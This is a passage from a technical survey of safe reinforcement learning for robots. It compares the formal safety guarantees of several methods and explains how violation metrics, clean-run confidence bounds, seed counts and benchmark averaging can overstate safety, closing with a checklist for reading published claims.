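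Terminal safe sets give a guarantee by a different argument. Wilcox and colleagues trace theirs to learning model predictive control, which Rosolia and Borrelli developed for systems with known dynamics. Suppose a plan ends at a state the robot passed through on an earlier successful run. After taking the first action, the robot can keep the rest of the plan and add the action it took from that state on that run. The new plan then ends at the next state of the earlier run, which is also in the safe set, so a valid plan exists at every step and the planner never needs a fallback.

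This requires exact predictions. If the first action takes the robot somewhere unexpected, the rest of the old plan may no longer be safe or end in the safe set.

The table compares the guarantees. "Average" refers to the expected cost of a policy.

| Method | Main assumptions | When it applies | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training under a tighter limit (Bai and colleagues) | Some policy is strictly below the limit | Final policy | Average |
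| Tightening at each update | Exact cost estimates, very small updates | Training and final policy | Average of the highest cost in a run |
| Allowances for each state | A baseline policy within the limit, exact calculations | Training and final policy | Average |
| Optimism and pessimism in small or linear CMDPs | A strictly safe policy, known features if linear | Every training episode | Average, with high probability |
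| Sampled dynamics | Gaussian noise, bounded model error, a safe starting policy | Training and final policy | Average, with high probability |
| Conformal calibration | New cases exchangeable with old ones | A fixed policy in use | Average share of dangerous plans accepted |
| Adaptive conformal filter (ACoFi) | The learned safety value reflects true safety | In use | Long-run share of steps |
| Known safe actions | A safe action in every permitted state | Training and final policy | Always |
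| Terminal safe set | Known deterministic dynamics, exact constraint, a safe first run | Every run | Always |

LS3 and Recovery RL are missing from the table because neither has a formal guarantee under learned models. LS3 keeps the terminal condition but relies on learned estimates, and no theorem connects its estimated risks to the true ones. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that continuous approximations of safe sets give up the theoretical guarantees.

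Recovery RL screens actions with a learned critic, and Zhao, Chen and colleagues note that such methods violate constraints when the critic is imperfect. A safety proof for Recovery RL would need bounds on the critic's error in the states the robot visits and on how often the recovery policy fails.

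## Testing whether the constraint holds

Neither LS3 nor Recovery RL has a proof of safety, so the evidence is the number of violations in test runs. The tester has to count these with the true indicator, not with the classifier the agent used for training or planning. Suppose an agent enters a forbidden state in 50 of 1,000 runs and a classifier detects 45 of them. If training against the classifier removes exactly those 45, the agent still violates the constraint in 5 runs per 1,000, but the classifier detects none of them, so its detection rate has fallen from 90% to 0%.

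Testing is easier than planning in one respect, because it requires evaluating the indicator only on states the robot actually reaches, not on predicted ones. Wilcox and colleagues assume that a program can do this for the states reached. That is simple in a simulator, but on a physical robot it may take an extra sensor or a person who reviews the recordings.

### What the usual measures leave out

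Most papers report the final policy's *episode cost*, which is the sum of the indicator over an episode, averaged over many episodes. This average doesn't show how many episodes contained a violation. In tests by Wagner and colleagues, a penalty method called P3O had an average cost of 0.22 on the swimmer's speed-limit task, and PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 22 on the task of driving in circles. The costs differ by a factor of 100, but the share of episodes with a violation was almost the same, at 12% for P3O and 14% for PPO-Lagrangian.

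The final policy's cost also does not include constraint violations during training. *CRAX* tracked four constrained methods as they trained on a task in which a humanoid must keep to a speed limit. All four were within the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it earlier in training.

Ray and colleagues proposed the *cost rate*, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode just met the limit. They acknowledge that early harm can have little effect on the average over a long run. Suppose an agent violates the constraint on 10% of its first million steps and 1% of all later ones. After 2 million steps, its cost rate is 0.055, more than twice the acceptable level. After 10 million, the rate is 0.019, which is below that level, although the number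 of violations has risen from 110,000 to 190,000.

The cost rate also doesn't show how much cost varies between episodes. An agent whose episode cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one whose cost is always 25. *CRAX* therefore reports *cumulative violation*, which averages only the cost above the limit and divides it by the limit. With a limit of 25, the alternating agent scores 0.5 and the steady one scores 0. Ray and colleagues argued against counting only the excess, because a safety violation does the same harm whether or not the agent is over its limit.

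Recovery RL uses a third measure, the ratio of successes to violations with 1 added to each count. An agent with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, and so does an agent with 1,000 successes and 90 violations. The score also depends on the number of test runs. A policy that succeeds every time without a violation scores 101 after 100 runs and 1,001 after 1,000. If a policy succeeds in 90% of runs and violates the constraint in the other 10%, its score rises only from 8.3 to 8.9.

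The share of episodes with at least one violation directly estimates the violation probability. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) measures this share on 100 separate test episodes by default. The share ignores how long a violation lasts, so it works best alongside the episode cost. Wagner and colleagues' "safe reward", which counts the return of every unsafe episode as 0, can mislead when returns are negative. On the point robot's goal task, CPO had an average return of −1.5 but a safe reward of −1.3, because replacing a negative return with 0 raises the average.

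### Few violations and no successes

On LS3's navigation task, the Recovery RL baseline violated the constraint in 0.1% of training episodes, a fifth of LS3's rate, but never reached the goal.

As Wilcox and colleagues point out, such an agent spends little time near the obstacle. If a robot approached the obstacle in only 1% of episodes and hit it in 10% of those, its violation rate would be 0.1%. On each approach, it would still be about 20 times as likely to hit the obstacle as LS3, which has to pass the obstacle whenever it succeeds.

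It helps to report how many episodes ended in neither a success nor a violation. In navigation, this was 0.7% of LS3's episodes and 99.9% of the baseline's. In the block-pushing task, it was 24.5% for LS3 and 48% for the baseline, so the baseline's lower violation rate there is also only weak evidence that it was more careful.

A tester can check a measure by applying it to an imaginary agent that never moves. If the hazards stay still too, this agent has a perfect episode cost, cost rate and violation rate. The ratio of successes to violations is a better measure here because it gives the motionless agent a score of only 1. Ray and colleagues' rule for comparing agents ranks every agent that meets the cost limit above every agent that doesn't. Under a limit of 25, the motionless agent therefore ranks above an agent with a cost of 26, however much reward that agent earns.

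### How many clean runs a limit requires

Suppose a policy has violation probability p and a tester runs it n times independently. The chance that every run is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

After n independent runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability p is about 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. At that confidence, 100 clean runs rule out a violation probability much above 3%, but not one of 1% or 2%. Twenty clean runs, a common number in robot experiments, give a bound of 14%.

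The table gives the number of runs needed to support a limit with 95% confidence.

| Limit on the violation probability | Runs needed with no violations | Runs needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. A policy with a true violation probability of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. If a researcher tests ten such policies, the chance that at least one completes all its runs without a violation is 40%. Anyone who picks the best of several policies therefore needs to test that policy again on new runs.

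The runs must also be independent and take place under conditions like those the policy will face in use. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, 2,995 runs from the same starting state are the same run repeated. The steps within a run are not independent either, so three episodes of 1,000 steps without a violation do not count as 3,000 runs without a violation.

Tests of this size take little time in simulation. A test of 2,995 episodes with 1,000 steps each takes about 3 million steps, while Wagner and colleagues trained each policy for 20 million. At 20,000 steps per second, roughly the highest speed that *CRAX* measured for Safety-Gymnasium, the test would take two and a half minutes. On a physical robot, at one minute per episode, it would take 50 hours.

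### Why more episodes cannot replace more seeds

Published experiments commonly use three to ten *seeds*, the numbers that start a program's random number generator. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the random choices made in training, so each seed normally produces a different policy. Running more episodes gives a better estimate of how often one policy violates the constraint, but better estimating how often the method produces an unsafe policy requires training with more seeds.

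The same formula applies to seeds. If all three training seeds produce safe policies, the 95% upper bound on the share of seeds that would produce an unsafe one is 63%. With five seeds it is 45%, and with ten it is 26%. Testing each policy for a million episodes would not lower these figures. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 seeds that all produce safe policies.

In Wagner and colleagues' results for the hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian's share of safe episodes averaged 60% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Because a share must lie between 0% and 100%, a spread this wide probably means that about three of the policies were nearly always safe and two almost never were, in which case the average does not describe any of them.

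The right test depends on whether the claim is about one policy or a training method. Someone who plans to use one particular policy needs to run it for many episodes and can ignore the other training seeds, while someone who recommends a training method needs many seeds as well as many episodes.

*CRAX* trained eight methods with 20 seeds on eight tasks to test how the number of seeds affects uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the average score extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results. These intervals are for average reward and cost, and estimating the chance of a rare training failure takes many more seeds.

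### What current benchmarks measure

Experiments on Safety-Gymnasium usually limit the average episode cost to 25. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) argue in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* that average cost masks rare but catastrophic failures, so they train their agent to limit the average cost of the worst episodes instead. With five seeds, the agent had the lowest cost on seven of ten tasks. Their main comparison still reports average cost.

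A limit of 25 can allow different rates of violation, depending on the discount factor γ. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the limit to a per-step limit by multiplying it by 1 − γ. This gives 0.025 (25 violations in 1,000 steps) when γ is 0.999 and 0.25 (250 violations in 1,000 steps) when γ is 0.99.

*CRAX* has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, for 24 combinations in total. It calls a method safe on a task if the average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. The table shows how often five of the eight methods were safe, and how often each had the highest return among the safe methods.

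| Method | Safe | Highest safe return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPO, cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 of 24 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| FOCOPS, a trust-region method | 83% | 6 of 24 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 of 24 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the safest method but rarely earned the most reward. On two of the easiest tasks, PPO met the limit even without a constraint, so meeting it on those tasks doesn't show that a safety method works. Learning from camera images was much harder. No method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks, and on the other three the constrained methods earned less reward and did not reliably meet the limit.

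Averaging across tasks and limits can hide failures. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested RCDT, a method that learns from recorded data, on the DSRL benchmark. They divided each cost by its limit, averaged the results over three limits and five seeds, and counted an average below 1 as safe. A policy with costs of 25, 30 and 40 under limits of 20, 40 and 80 would score 0.83 and count as safe, even though it exceeds the strictest limit.

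RCDT's cost averaged 0.95 times the limit over 17 Safety Gym tasks, but it exceeded the limit on four of them, reaching 2.46 times the limit at its highest. FISOR, an earlier method, averaged 3.81 times the limit, but it stayed within the limit on 11 tasks, compared with RCDT's 13. FISOR's average was high because its cost was more than ten times the limit on a few tasks.

### Results at a limit of zero

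In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero for every constrained method and report that CPO, its variant PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching it. They are inconsistent about which methods were safest. They first write that methods with a safety layer, which corrects the policy's actions, reduce costs the most, but in a later comparison on four sets of tests they rank these methods last for safety and the Lagrangian methods first. The choice of robot may explain part of the difference, because the safety layers worked on simple robots but did badly on complex ones such as the four-legged Ant.

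GUARD's summary charts also divide each cost by an unconstrained agent's cost. If the unconstrained agent has 50 violations per episode, a method with a score of 0.1 still has five. These relative scores are useful for comparing methods, but they don't show whether any method came close to zero violations.

In tests by Wagner and colleagues, results were only slightly better on the two pushing tasks than on the two goal tasks. Their own method was safe in 71% and 79% of episodes on the pushing tasks. Among the ten other methods, the highest safety rate on any of the four tasks was CPO's 93% when a car had to push an object, but CPO's safe reward there was −1.3. No method with a positive safe reward was safe in more than 79% of episodes on any of the four tasks, so these methods violated the constraint in at least one episode out of five, even though the simulator gives the exact indicator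 value at every step.

Even the 100% results for the hopper are less conclusive than they look. Wagner and colleagues averaged them over the latest 50 episodes during training. Fifty episodes without a violation from one policy would still leave an upper bound of 5.8% on the violation rate. If each episode lasted 1,000 steps, the 50 episodes would also include at least three versions of the policy, because training updated it every 20,000 steps.

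### A checklist for published claims

1. **Indicator.** Did the researchers count violations with the true indicator, and check it often enough to catch brief ones?
2. **Limit.** Does it apply to the average cost or to the chance of any violation? Are the costs discounted?
3. **Task.** How often did the agent succeed, and how many episodes ended in neither success nor violation?
4. **Reference.** Would an unconstrained agent, or one that never moves, also have met the limit?
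5. **Episodes.** How many independent test runs did the final policy have? If all were clean, divide 3 by that number and compare the result with the claimed violation probability.
6. **Seeds.** How many policies did the researchers train, and how did the worst one do?
7. **Selection.** If they chose the best policy or setting, did they test it again on new runs?
8. **Averages.** Does the method meet the limit on each task and at each setting, or only on average?
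9. **Training.** If the agent learned on a physical system, how many violations happened before the final policy?
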